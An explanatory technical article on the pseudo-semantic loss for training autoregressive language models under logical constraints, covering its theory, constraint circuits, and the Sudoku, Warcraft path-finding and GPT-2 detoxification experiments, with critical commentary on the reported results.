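# The pseudo-semantic loss for training language models under logical constraints

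## Why a language model's chance of obeying a rule is hard to compute

The pseudo-semantic loss is a training penalty that pushes a language model towards outputs that satisfy a logical rule, such as the rules of Sudoku or a ban on certain words. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, NeurIPS 2023) introduced it. It builds on the semantic loss, which *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced for networks that predict every part of an output separately. The semantic loss is calculated from the probability that the output will obey the rule. But a language model writes one token (a word, part of a word, a Sudoku digit or some other unit of output) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Nobody has an efficient general method to compute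 the probability for such a model, so the pseudo-semantic loss uses an estimate instead.

### Rules, probabilities and the semantic loss

Ahmed and colleagues write rules in Boolean logic by giving each pairing of a position and a token a true-or-false variable. The variable $Y_{ij}$ is true when position $i$ of the output holds token $j$, so exactly one variable is true at each position (one-hot encoding). A constraint is a formula over these variables that every complete output either satisfies or violates.

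A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and nine possible digits, which gives 729 variables. The constraint forbids any digit from appearing twice in a row, column or 3×3 square, which amounts to 7,290 prohibitions of the form "cell 1 and cell 2 do not both hold a 5". A list of banned words similarly forbids each word from starting at any position where it would fit, so a two-token word yields one prohibition on that pair of tokens for each possible starting position. Almost any text satisfies the banned-word constraint, while a Sudoku puzzle normally has one solution.

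An autoregressive model, the kind that writes each token in the light of all earlier ones, assigns a probability to a complete output $y$ of $n$ tokens by the chain rule:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A fully factorised distribution drops the dependence on earlier tokens. Here $z$ stands for the network's internal summary of the input:

$$p(y \mid z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid z)$$

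Suppose an output has two positions, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is "01" half the time and "10" the other half. An autoregressive model can pick the first digit with even odds and then always write the opposite digit. A fully factorised distribution that gives even odds at each position assigns a probability of one quarter to each of 00, 01, 10 and 11, so half of its outputs are wrong. But its probabilities are easier to calculate, because the probability of a token at one position is a single number that doesn't depend on the tokens at other positions.

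The constraint probability is the total probability of all outputs that satisfy the constraint $\alpha$, and the semantic loss is its negative logarithm:

$$p(\alpha) = \sum_{y \text{ satisfies } \alpha} p(y), \qquad \text{semantic loss} = -\log p(\alpha)$$

A model that puts 80 per cent of its probability on outputs that satisfy the rule has a loss of 0.22, and one that puts 1 per cent on them has a loss of 4.6. The loss does not depend on which satisfying output is the right one, so it needs no labelled answers. Developers normally add a weighted version of it to an ordinary training loss.

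Xu and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is the only function that meets a short list of axioms. One axiom requires that a stricter constraint never give a smaller loss than a looser one. Two formulas with the same meaning therefore give the same loss, which is not true of penalties based on fuzzy logic. In one experiment, a small network that predicted shortest paths on a 4×4 grid got 86 per cent of individual edges right, but only 7 per cent of its outputs were valid paths. Adding the semantic loss, which penalizes whole outputs, raised the share of valid paths to 70 per cent and the share of entirely correct answers from 5.6 to 28.5 per cent, though accuracy on single edges fell slightly, to 83 per cent.

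Ordinary language-model training is a special case of the same formula. If the constraint is "the output is exactly this text", only one output satisfies it, so the sum has one term and the semantic loss equals the usual next-token loss summed over the text. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They also measure how strict a constraint is by the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of truth assignments that satisfy it. An exact text of $n$ tokens scores $n$ bits, the maximum for a satisfiable constraint over $n$ predictions, while a rule that exactly one of two predictions holds scores one bit. They suggest that replacing next-token training with looser rules may therefore not give a stronger learning signal, though they trained no models to test this.

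An analysis that treats each token prediction as a separate event in a fixed context assumes a fully factorised distribution. For a single text, this assumption makes no difference, because each position has only one possible sequence of earlier tokens. When many texts satisfy a constraint, the earlier tokens differ from one text to the next, which makes the sum of the texts' probabilities much harder to compute.

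### Two sources of hardness

Computing a constraint probability is #P-hard in general. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. The standard example is counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a Boolean formula. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in #P, where "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem. Ahmed and colleagues trace the difficulty of computing a constraint probability to both the constraint and the distribution.

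The probability of satisfying a constraint can be easy to compute even when the constraint has a huge number of solutions. For example, about $10^{29}$ assignments satisfy the rule "exactly 50 of these 100 variables are true", but under a fully factorised distribution we can compute the rule's exact probability with a table of a few thousand entries. The table lists, for each $i$ and $j$, the chance that $j$ of the first $i$ variables are true, and each entry follows from two earlier ones.

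Other constraints have no such shortcut. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, give the example of patterns described by a nondeterministic automaton, a simple machine that reads a string and may have several possible moves at each step. Counting the strings of a given length that such a machine accepts is among the hardest problems in #P, even without a language model. A common remedy is to translate the constraint into a circuit of logic gates that allows the sum to be computed in one pass, but Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that the circuit can grow exponentially. Ahmed and colleagues assume that a compact circuit exists, which they say holds for many constraints of practical interest.

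The table above becomes impractically large for an autoregressive model. Before, it only had to track how many variables were true, but now the chance that variable 51 is true depends on *which* of the first 50 were true. The table would need a separate entry for each of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible combinations of their values.

The probability of obeying a rule is hard to compute even when the rule constrains only one later token. Given any particular 49 tokens, the model directly gives the probability that the fiftieth is "the". The overall probability, however, is a sum over every possible sequence of 49 tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{230}$ of them. Ahmed and colleagues infer that the problem is #P-hard from a 1993 result by Dan Roth on Bayesian networks, a family of probability models that autoregressive models can reproduce.

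In April 2026, Pachet and Roy proved the same thing more directly in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026). They build an autoregressive model from a Boolean formula with $m$ variables. The model first writes $m$ random bits, which represent a truth assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise, it writes one more symbol and then ends. Every next-token probability is easy to compute because it requires at most checking one assignment against the formula. But the probability that the text ends right after the $m$ bits equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^m$. For the formula "A or B", three of the four assignments satisfy it, so the probability is 75 per cent. An algorithm that could compute this probability quickly for every formula could also solve the counting problem quickly.

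The constraint in this proof, "the text has exactly this length", is about as simple as constraints get. It is a regular constraint, meaning that a machine with finitely many states can check it, so all the hardness comes from the model. Pachet and Roy also identify cases that stay easy. Requiring a fixed opening adds no difficulty, because the model just continues from it. Regular constraints remain manageable when the model is also finite-state, such as a Markov chain, because its predictions depend only on a bounded summary of the past.

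The theorem concerns exact computation in the worst case, and its proof uses models constructed for that purpose. It does not show how hard the computation is for any particular trained language model, and it does not rule out approximation. A few hundred samples from the "A or B" model would give an estimate close to 75 per cent. But training also requires a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and a sampled output either passes or fails, which provides no gradient. Earlier methods worked around this with special gradient estimators. Ahmed and colleagues wanted an approximation that still spreads probability over many outputs, so that the result varies smoothly with the parameters.

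### The dispute over independence

Most systems in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic, adopt full factorisation because the sum then takes much less computation. Researchers disagree about its drawbacks. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that it makes networks overconfident and training difficult.

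Their example is a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. If the network predicts the two lamps independently, the constraint probability is $1 - p(\text{red})\,p(\text{green})$. The semantic loss reaches zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero, so the network ends up certain that a particular lamp is off, without evidence for it. It cannot represent exactly one lamp being on with even odds of which. They prove more generally that a fully factorised distribution reaches zero loss only if it fixes some variables to values that guarantee the constraint whatever values the others take. They also prove that the loss is convex, which would rule out poor local minima, only when the constraint just fixes the values of individual variables. For a constraint such as "exactly one of these two is true", the zero-loss solutions are isolated points. These results describe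 the space of probabilities, not the network's weights, so they suggest that training may be difficult but don't prove it.

The push towards certainty can also be useful when each input has exactly one right class, as in the 2018 experiments on handwritten digits. With only 100 labelled images, a network improved from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent accuracy when the semantic loss trained it to assign a single class to each unlabelled image.

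In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) repeated the traffic-light example with pairs of digit images, using 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one. Each pair was labelled only by whether it obeyed the rule, and the loss penalised errors both on pairs that obeyed it and on pairs that broke it. Two independent networks learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the rule-breaking pairs, the bias appeared: the system reported both lamps off for every input, even when both were on. They concluded that the 2024 paper had used a "truncated", non-standard semantic loss.

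This is hard to defend as a point about definitions, because Xu and colleagues' formal definition contains only the term for satisfying the constraint, as the 2024 paper says. The reply is more convincing about practice, since Xu and colleagues added the loss to ordinary supervised training rather than using it alone. The reply's experiment shows that examples of rule-breaking can remove the bias, at least on this problem.

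The problem may have been an easy one. In their response, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) note that a pair breaks the rule only when both lamps are on, so the label of a rule-breaking pair reveals both digits. They chose a task where the label reveals only whether two digits differ. All 20 runs of an independent model learned to predict the label, but 11 of them swapped the 0s and the 1s. The data don't show which digit is which, so the sensible belief about a differing pair is that 01 and 10 have probability 1/2 each, which no fully factorised distribution can represent.

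Dropping independence alone did not fix this. With the plain semantic loss, an autoregressive network had an average gap of 55 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on the digits, the same as the independent network. The gap shrank to 10 points when the researchers also switched to a loss that favours an even spread over all satisfying answers. So the limits on what a factorised distribution can represent are real, and the reply itself concedes them for systems with a fixed, finite set of symbols. They matter when the data leave several answers open, but the choice of loss matters too. Marra and colleagues similarly call independence a modelling choice and confine the negative results to systems that impose it.

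The pseudo-semantic loss treats positions as independent only in the local distribution it builds around a sampled output to score the rule. The language model stays autoregressive and can still represent "01 or 10".

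## How the loss is computed around one sampled output

The estimate behind the pseudo-semantic loss goes back to the British statistician Julian Besag, who studied data in which every part may depend on the others. One example in his work is a disease that insects carry between tomato plants. The chance that one plant is sick, given the state of all the others, may be simple to write down even when the probability of a whole field of sick and healthy plants is not. In 1975 Besag proposed multiplying the simple quantities together to get what he called a pseudolikelihood:

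$$\text{pseudolikelihood}(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ means every position of $y$ except $i$. The pseudolikelihood conditions each token on both earlier and later ones, while the chain rule uses only earlier ones. Besag used this product of conditional probabilities to fit the parameters of spatial models, and noted that it equals the true likelihood only when the parts are independent. Otherwise, the product is "not the joint probability of anything", as Green (2011) writes in *Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010*, a lecture on Besag's work.

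Suppose a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1, with probability 0.45 each for 00 and 11 and 0.05 each for 01 and 10. The constraint is that the two tokens match, so the true constraint probability is 0.90. If either token is 0, the other is also 0 with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the pseudolikelihood of 00 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The pseudolikelihood is also 0.81 for 11, and 0.01 each for 01 and 10. These four numbers add up to 1.64, so they are not probabilities, and adding the two for matching tokens would give a constraint "probability" of 1.62.

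Ahmed and colleagues give a different reason why the pseudolikelihood is not enough. Summing it over all satisfying outputs would still take too long, because different solutions need different conditional probabilities. For example, the output 00 needs the probability of a 0 given that the other bit is 0, while 11 needs the probability of a 1 given that the other bit is 1. This is manageable for two solutions, but there are about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$ valid Sudoku grids (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, 2023). Any two valid grids differ in more than one cell, so every cell has different surroundings in the two grids, and a program could not reuse any conditional probability from one grid in the other.

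### The local distribution

The remedy is to take the conditional probabilities from one output and use them for all the others. The model first generates a sample $\tilde{y}$. The local distribution around that sample then gives any output $y$ the probability

$$\tilde{p}_{\tilde{y}}(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \tilde{y}_{-i})$$

This formula differs from Besag's only in the tilde on the right, which fixes the context of each position and so makes the result a genuine fully factorised distribution.

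Around the sample 00, each token is 0 with probability 0.9, because its neighbour in the sample is 0. The local distribution gives 0.81 to 00, 0.09 each to 01 and 10, and 0.01 to 11, so the tokens match with probability 0.82. By symmetry, the probability of a match around 11 is also 0.82. Around the sample 01, the first token is more likely to be 1 because its neighbour is 1, and the second is more likely to be 0 because its neighbour is 0. The most likely output is therefore 10, the reverse of the sample, and the tokens match with probability only 0.18.

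The pseudo-semantic loss averages these local constraint probabilities over the samples that the model would produce, and then takes the negative logarithm:

$$\text{pseudo-semantic loss} = -\log \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim p} \Big[ \sum_{y \text{ satisfies } \alpha} \; \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \tilde{y}_{-i}) \Big]$$

In the example, the model produces a matching sample 90 per cent of the time, so the average local estimate is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. A fully factorised distribution with the right overall frequencies would give each token even odds, for an estimate of 0.50. The local estimate closes more than half of the gap between 0.50 and the true value of 0.90. If a model's positions are independent, every sample leads to the same local distribution, which is the model itself, and the pseudo-semantic loss equals the semantic loss.

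The estimate can be too low or too high. For the opposite rule, that the two tokens differ, it is 1 − 0.756 = 0.244, above the true probability of 0.10.

### From a sample to a loss

Besag's models supplied the conditional probabilities directly, and the probability of the whole was the hard part. With an autoregressive model it is the other way round. The model can score any complete output quickly, but it predicts each token from earlier tokens only, so the probability of a token given both sides takes extra work. The algorithm that Ahmed and colleagues print gets it by comparing complete outputs that differ at a single position:

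$$p(y_i = v \mid \tilde{y}_{-i}) = \frac{p(\tilde{y} \text{ with } v \text{ at position } i)}{\sum_{v'} p(\tilde{y} \text{ with } v' \text{ at position } i)}$$

Suppose the model samples 00. For each position, the algorithm makes one copy of the sample per possible token and writes that token into the position. This yields 00 and 10 for the first position, and 00 and 01 for the second. The model scores all four copies in one batch, giving 0.45 and 0.05 for each position. The algorithm divides each pair by its sum to get 0.9 and 0.1. It then passes these numbers through a circuit that encodes the constraint, obtains 0.82, and returns $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20, as the loss.

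The next-token probabilities that the model computed while generating the sample don't take later tokens into account, although reusing them would take less computation. Before generating anything, the model gives the first token an equal chance of being 0 or 1. After a 0, it gives the second token a 90 per cent chance of being 0. Treating those two predictions as independent would put the chance of a match at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50, which is no better than ignoring the dependence between the tokens altogether.

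The number of copies is the length of the output times the size of the vocabulary. A Sudoku grid needs 81 × 9 = 729 copies. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a 20-token text needs about a million. Ahmed and colleagues therefore score only a shortlist of likely tokens in their GPT-2 experiments, and they acknowledge memory use as a limitation.

### Constraint circuits

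The local distribution removes the difficulty that comes from the model, but a program must still add up the probabilities of all the outputs that satisfy the constraint. A constraint circuit does this without listing them. It is a graph of AND and OR gates whose inputs are the constraint's true-or-false variables and their negations. The program assigns each input its probability, then multiplies at AND gates and adds at OR gates. The final gate's output is the constraint probability.

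For the two-token example, let $A$ mean "the first token is 1" and $B$ mean "the second token is 1". The matching rule is "($A$ and $B$) or (not $A$ and not $B$)". Around the sample 00, $A$ and $B$ each have probability 0.1, so the circuit computes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the gate's inputs are independent, so the circuit must be *decomposable*, meaning that the inputs of an AND gate share no variables. The formula "$A$ and $A$" breaks this rule. If $A$ is true with probability 0.1, the formula is too, but multiplying its two inputs gives 0.01.

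Adding the probabilities of an OR gate's inputs is valid only if no two inputs can be true together, a property called *determinism*. The formula "$A$ or $B$" lacks this property. If $A$ and $B$ are independent and each has probability 0.1, adding gives 0.20, which counts the output 11 (both true) twice. The correct probability is 0.19. The equivalent formula "$A$, or (not $A$ and $B$)" has no overlap and gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

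A circuit is *smooth* if all the inputs of each OR gate mention the same variables. The repaired formula is not smooth, because its first branch leaves out $B$. The probability is still correct, since the probabilities of $B$ and "not $B$" add up to 1. But a program that used the circuit to count solutions would count one in that branch instead of two (10 and 11). Joining the branch to "$B$ or not $B$" with an AND gate fixes the count.

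*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) reports that a program can always make a circuit smooth in polynomial time while preserving determinism and decomposability, which are hard to ensure. Determinism is worth the effort because the solutions of a decomposable circuit can't be counted quickly without it unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

Compiling a formula into a circuit can take a long time, but a developer needs to do it only once, because the formula stays the same throughout training and only the input probabilities change. Each pass through the circuit takes time proportional to its size. The circuit consists of sums and products, so standard software can also compute its gradient.

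Constraint circuits stay small by reusing parts. The table for "exactly 50 of these 100 variables are true" is one such circuit. Each entry is an OR of two cases, one where the latest variable is true and one where it is false. Two later entries can reuse the same earlier entry.

Not every rule allows this much sharing. For example, the rule for one row of a Sudoku requires each of $n$ cells to hold one digit and each of $n$ digits to appear once. A circuit that works through the row cell by cell needs a separate part for every possible set of digits already used. Nine digits have 512 such sets, which is manageable, but the 25 symbols of a giant Sudoku have more than 33 million. *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (de Colnet, 2021) shows, in a proof about a broader family of constraints, that every decomposable circuit for this rule grows exponentially with $n$,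 however it is designed.

A full 9×9 grid imposes 27 of these rules on overlapping cells. In *Semantic Strengthening*, Ahmed and colleagues write that exact circuits do not scale to large problems of this kind. Merging two circuits into one that is still decomposable and deterministic is NP-hard in general. Their method first treats the rules as independent, then merges only those that depend on each other most. Clues also help, because a puzzle with few empty cells leaves a much smaller constraint than a blank grid.

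The order in which the compiler considers the variables can matter just as much. Ahmed and colleagues warn that a bad order can make a circuit exponentially larger. For example, a constraint might require the two tokens in each of 20 binary pairs to match. A circuit that handles one pair at a time has to keep track of only one token, but a circuit that goes through the first token of every pair before any of the second tokens has to keep track of 20, which takes about a million separate cases. The circuits that Ahmed and colleagues use have some extra freedom here, because their OR gates can branch on whole formulas instead of single variables. For some constraints, this makes them exponentially smaller than finite-state machines, as Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck explain in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (2024).

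### The effect of using one sample

The definition of the loss averages over all possible samples, but the algorithm draws only one. For the matching rule, nine samples out of ten give 0.82, which is reasonably close to the true value. For the rule "both tokens are 1", the result depends heavily on which sample the algorithm draws.

| Sample | Chance of drawing it | Estimate for "the tokens match" | Estimate for "both tokens are 1" |
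|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 01 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| True probability | | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The local distribution around the sample 00 gives two 1s a probability of 0.01, while the model gives them 0.45. The estimate is too low because the local distribution treats changes to the two tokens as independent and unlikely, although in the model the tokens nearly always change together. Around the sample 11, the estimate is too high, at 0.81.

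Training with the loss computed from one sample at a time minimises a quantity that is, on average, at least as large as the defined loss. This follows from Jensen's inequality, though the paper does not derive it: the average of $-\log x$ is never smaller than $-\log$ of the average of $x$. For the matching rule the gap is small, with a single-sample average of 0.35 against a defined loss of 0.28. For "both tokens are 1" the gap is larger, 2.41 against 0.97, mostly because the sample 00 has a loss of 4.6. Averaging the estimates from several samples before taking the logarithm would narrow the gap, but each sample needs its own full set of copies.

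The other consequence concerns the gradient. Write $f(\tilde{y})$ for the local constraint probability around a sample. A change in the model's parameters affects the average of $f$ in two ways, because it changes both the local distributions and the chance of drawing each sample:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{y})] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(\tilde{y})] + \mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{y})\, \nabla \log p(\tilde{y})]$$

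The printed algorithm treats the sample as fixed, so it omits the last term, which would make samples in good neighbourhoods more likely. Suppose the two-token model has one adjustable number, $s$, which is the total probability of 00 and 11. The model divides $s$ evenly between those two outputs and the remaining probability evenly between 01 and 10. At $s = 0.9$, the full derivative with respect to $s$ is 1.92, and the algorithm computes 1.28 of it, or two thirds.

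A single update can make matching tokens less likely. Around the sample 01, which breaks the rule, the local probability of a match is $2s(1-s)$. This rises as $s$ falls towards one half, so training on this sample would lower $s$. Such samples are rare at $s = 0.9$, and the average update still raises $s$.

Leaving out the extra term may be a sensible trade-off. The standard way to estimate it is REINFORCE, which weights each sample by its score. In *Semantic Strengthening*, Ahmed and colleagues describe its estimates as so variable that learning becomes very hard. They also point out that checking whether samples obey a rule gives almost no signal when nearly all of them fail or nearly all pass. The local distribution avoids that problem because even a sample that breaks the rule usually has some neighbours that obey it.

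### How closely the local distribution follows GPT-2

Ahmed and colleagues tested the approximation by comparing local distributions with GPT-2's own distribution. They first measured entropy, which describes how widely a distribution spreads its probability. GPT-2 had an entropy of 80.89 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about $2 \times 10^{24}$ texts. The local distribution had 35.08 bits, equivalent to about 36 billion texts, so it covers far more than the sample itself but only a tiny part of GPT-2's range.

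They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the local distribution to GPT-2:

$$\text{KL}(\tilde{p}_{\tilde{y}} \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y} \tilde{p}_{\tilde{y}}(y) \log_2 \frac{\tilde{p}_{\tilde{y}}(y)}{p(y)}$$

The result was 4.8 bits, where zero would mean identical distributions. The authors conclude that the local distribution is faithful to GPT-2 near the sample, and they rely on the same conclusion in their 2024 paper.

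That conclusion is fair for the neighbourhood, but the measure cannot detect likely texts elsewhere that the local distribution misses. The formula weights each text by its local probability, so a text with very low local probability adds almost nothing to the total, however likely GPT-2 is to write it. In the two-token example, the local distribution around 00 gives 11 a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.45, yet the divergence is only 0.78 bits. The divergence in the opposite direction, which uses the model's probabilities as weights, is 2.0 bits.

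A divergence of 4.8 bits also allows large errors. For example, a distribution would have this divergence if it kept GPT-2's relative probabilities within a region that holds 3.6 per cent of GPT-2's probability and gave zero to everything else. If only the texts in that region satisfied a constraint, this distribution would put the constraint probability at 1, while GPT-2 would put it at 0.036.

The loss as defined is less affected by such errors than any single local distribution, because texts far from one sample may be close to another. But the test on GPT-2 did not measure how close the averaged estimate is to the true constraint probability, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the approximation guarantees in general.

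## What the Sudoku, shortest-path and toxicity experiments found

In 2023, Ahmed and colleagues tested the loss on filling in Sudoku grids, finding routes across maps from the video game Warcraft II, and making GPT-2 write less toxic text. For the first two tasks, they report exact accuracy, the share of outputs that are a correct answer, and consistent accuracy, the share that satisfy the constraint, whether or not they are correct. For the third, they trained with a list of banned words but measured toxicity, which doesn't depend only on those words.

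### Sudoku

The Sudoku dataset has 9,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles, each with 10 of its 81 cells blank. An ordinary search program solves such puzzles almost instantly. Each puzzle has only one valid solution, so exact and consistent accuracy are the same.

The autoregressive model was a recurrent network, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time, keeping a summary of the earlier items. It solved 22.4 per cent of the 1,000 test puzzles without the new loss and 28.2 per cent with it. If mistakes in each puzzle's ten blanks were independent, the new loss would have raised the accuracy on each blank from about 86 to 88 per cent.

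The table separates the effect of the loss from the effect of switching to an autoregressive model. All figures are percentages of test outputs.

| Model | Sudoku: solved | Warcraft: cheapest path | Warcraft: valid path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 16.8 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Separate predictions, semantic loss | 22.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| Autoregressive | 22.4 | 62.0 | 76.6 |
| Autoregressive, pseudo-semantic loss | 28.2 | 66.0 | 79.0 |

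On Sudoku, replacing a ten-layer convolutional network, which fills in all the cells at once, with the recurrent network raised accuracy by 5.6 points. The pseudo-semantic loss then added 5.8. (The paper's text puts the best model 7.10 points ahead of the convolutional network with the semantic loss, but the figures in its table differ by 6.10.)

The semantic-loss baseline may be weaker than its name suggests. In *Semantic Strengthening*, published earlier the same year, Ahmed and colleagues report the same 22.1 per cent on the same data for the product t-norm, a method that multiplies the probabilities of the individual Sudoku rules as if they were independent. The semantic loss does not make that assumption. The earlier paper also got the same convolutional network to 28.0 per cent by merging some of the rules, a result the later table leaves out. That is only two puzzles short of the new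 loss's 28.2 per cent, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the new loss for Sudoku itself, though it does show that the new loss can improve an autoregressive model.

With 1,000 test puzzles, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance in the choice of puzzles probably doesn't explain a 5.8-point gain. But results also vary between training runs, and the paper doesn't report this variation for any of the three tasks.

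### Shortest paths on Warcraft maps

Each Warcraft map is an image with an underlying 12×12 grid. The cost of crossing a cell depends on its terrain (water costs more than earth), and the task is to find the lowest-cost path from the top left corner to the bottom right. The constraint requires only a valid path between the two corners, so the model has to learn the costs from 10,000 training maps with their solutions.

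The baseline is ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, which predicts every part of the path separately. The autoregressive model adds a recurrent network that predicts the path one edge at a time. This change accounts for 19.7 points of the 22.1-point improvement in validity, probably because a model that predicts edges in order can start each one where the last one ended.

The pseudo-semantic loss raised exact accuracy by 4.0 points and consistent accuracy by 2.4 points. On a test set of about 1,000 maps, both gains have a standard error of around two points, so the evidence for an effect is weaker than on Sudoku. With the loss, 21 per cent of the outputs were still not valid paths, and another 13 per cent were valid but not the shortest.

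A penalty during training cannot guarantee that the outputs will obey the rule. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, had already built the path constraint into the output layer of a ResNet-18. Every output was a valid path, and 78.2 per cent were the shortest. The 2023 table repeats both of that paper's baselines but omits this better result. The layer was clearly the stronger method for route-finding, but the technique does not carry over directly to a language model. For this task it used a mixture of fully factorised distributions, which a circuit can combine exactly with the constraint.

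Other approaches have a network learn only the cost of each cell and use a conventional algorithm to find the route. The best of these reach 97 to 99 per cent on the same grid size, according to *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024). Comparisons across papers need care, because even the plain ResNet-18 has an exact accuracy of 55.0 per cent in the 2022 paper, 44.8 in *Semantic Strengthening* and 23.0 in the 2024 work.

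### How the toxicity test works

The prompts in the third experiment come from a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of a toxicity scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22 per cent of the prompts are toxic by themselves.

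The toxicity scale comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw for moderating online comments. The service defines a toxic comment as rude or unreasonable and likely to drive others out of the conversation, and it scores each text from 0 to 1. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the service's scores, compared with 0.83 for documents written by people.

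For each prompt, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation is toxic. Even a model whose continuations were toxic only 1 per cent of the time, whatever the prompt, would have a toxicity probability of 22 per cent.

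The main competing method was SGEAT (Self-Generation Enabled domain-Adaptive Training), which Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*. The model generates 100,000 texts, Perspective scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the less toxic half. The simplest version, in which the model generates the texts without a prompt, lowered toxicity probability from 59 to 38 per cent on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

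Fine-tuning of this kind can damage a model's general ability to predict text, so both papers also report perplexity. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token of some held-out text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 26 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 26 tokens.

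### Results on GPT-2

Ahmed and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. They fine-tuned it as in SGEAT and added the pseudo-semantic loss, with a constraint that bans a list of offensive words.

| Model | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 67.27% | 25.85 |
| SGEAT | 14.05% | 35.72% | 28.72 |
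| SGEAT with the pseudo-semantic loss | 9.80% | 20.07% | 28.14 |

Compared with SGEAT, adding the loss cut toxicity probability by almost a third overall and by 44 per cent on toxic prompts. Perplexity was no higher than with SGEAT, although both fine-tuned models predict text somewhat worse than the original GPT-2.

Most of the improvement over SGEAT is on toxic prompts. These make up about 22 per cent of the dataset, so the overall figures imply that toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell only from about 8 per cent to about 7, after SGEAT had already reduced it from 25.

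A developer can also ban a list of words directly, by setting their probability to zero while the model writes. This has a limited effect on toxicity. In the 2020 tests, it lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 88 to 81 per cent on toxic prompts and from 48 to 43 per cent on the others. Wang and colleagues explain that a filter cannot catch a sentence such as "poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", which contains no banned word.

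When Ahmed and colleagues combined word banning with SGEAT, however, the model was less toxic on non-toxic prompts than the one trained with the pseudo-semantic loss alone. A developer who cares mainly about such prompts could therefore skip the new loss and use word banning, which needs no extra training. The perplexities do not help in choosing between the two. A model with banned words gives zero probability to any text that contains one, which makes its perplexity on that text infinite, and the paper measures the word-banning models only on the less toxic half of the held-out text.

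Ahmed and colleagues claim state-of-the-art detoxification in their abstract, based on a comparison with SGEAT, then a leading fine-tuning method. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, DExperts had lower toxicity than SGEAT, at 18 per cent. DExperts steers the model during generation with two further models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. This made generation three times slower, nearly doubled perplexity and lowered accuracy on other language tasks by eight points, so SGEAT may still be the more useful baseline.

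### The role of the toxic text

The printed algorithm builds each local distribution around a fresh sample from the model, but the appendix describes a different procedure for GPT-2. Ahmed and colleagues took the 100,000 texts that GPT-2 had written before fine-tuning, used the less toxic half for ordinary training, and applied the pseudo-semantic loss to the more toxic half.

Computing the loss around toxic sentences makes practical sense because banned words are much more likely there. Around an ordinary sentence, those words have almost no probability, so the loss is close to zero and the model learns little from it. But a loss computed around toxic sentences no longer estimates how often the current model breaks the rule, because those sentences are not a representative sample of what it writes.

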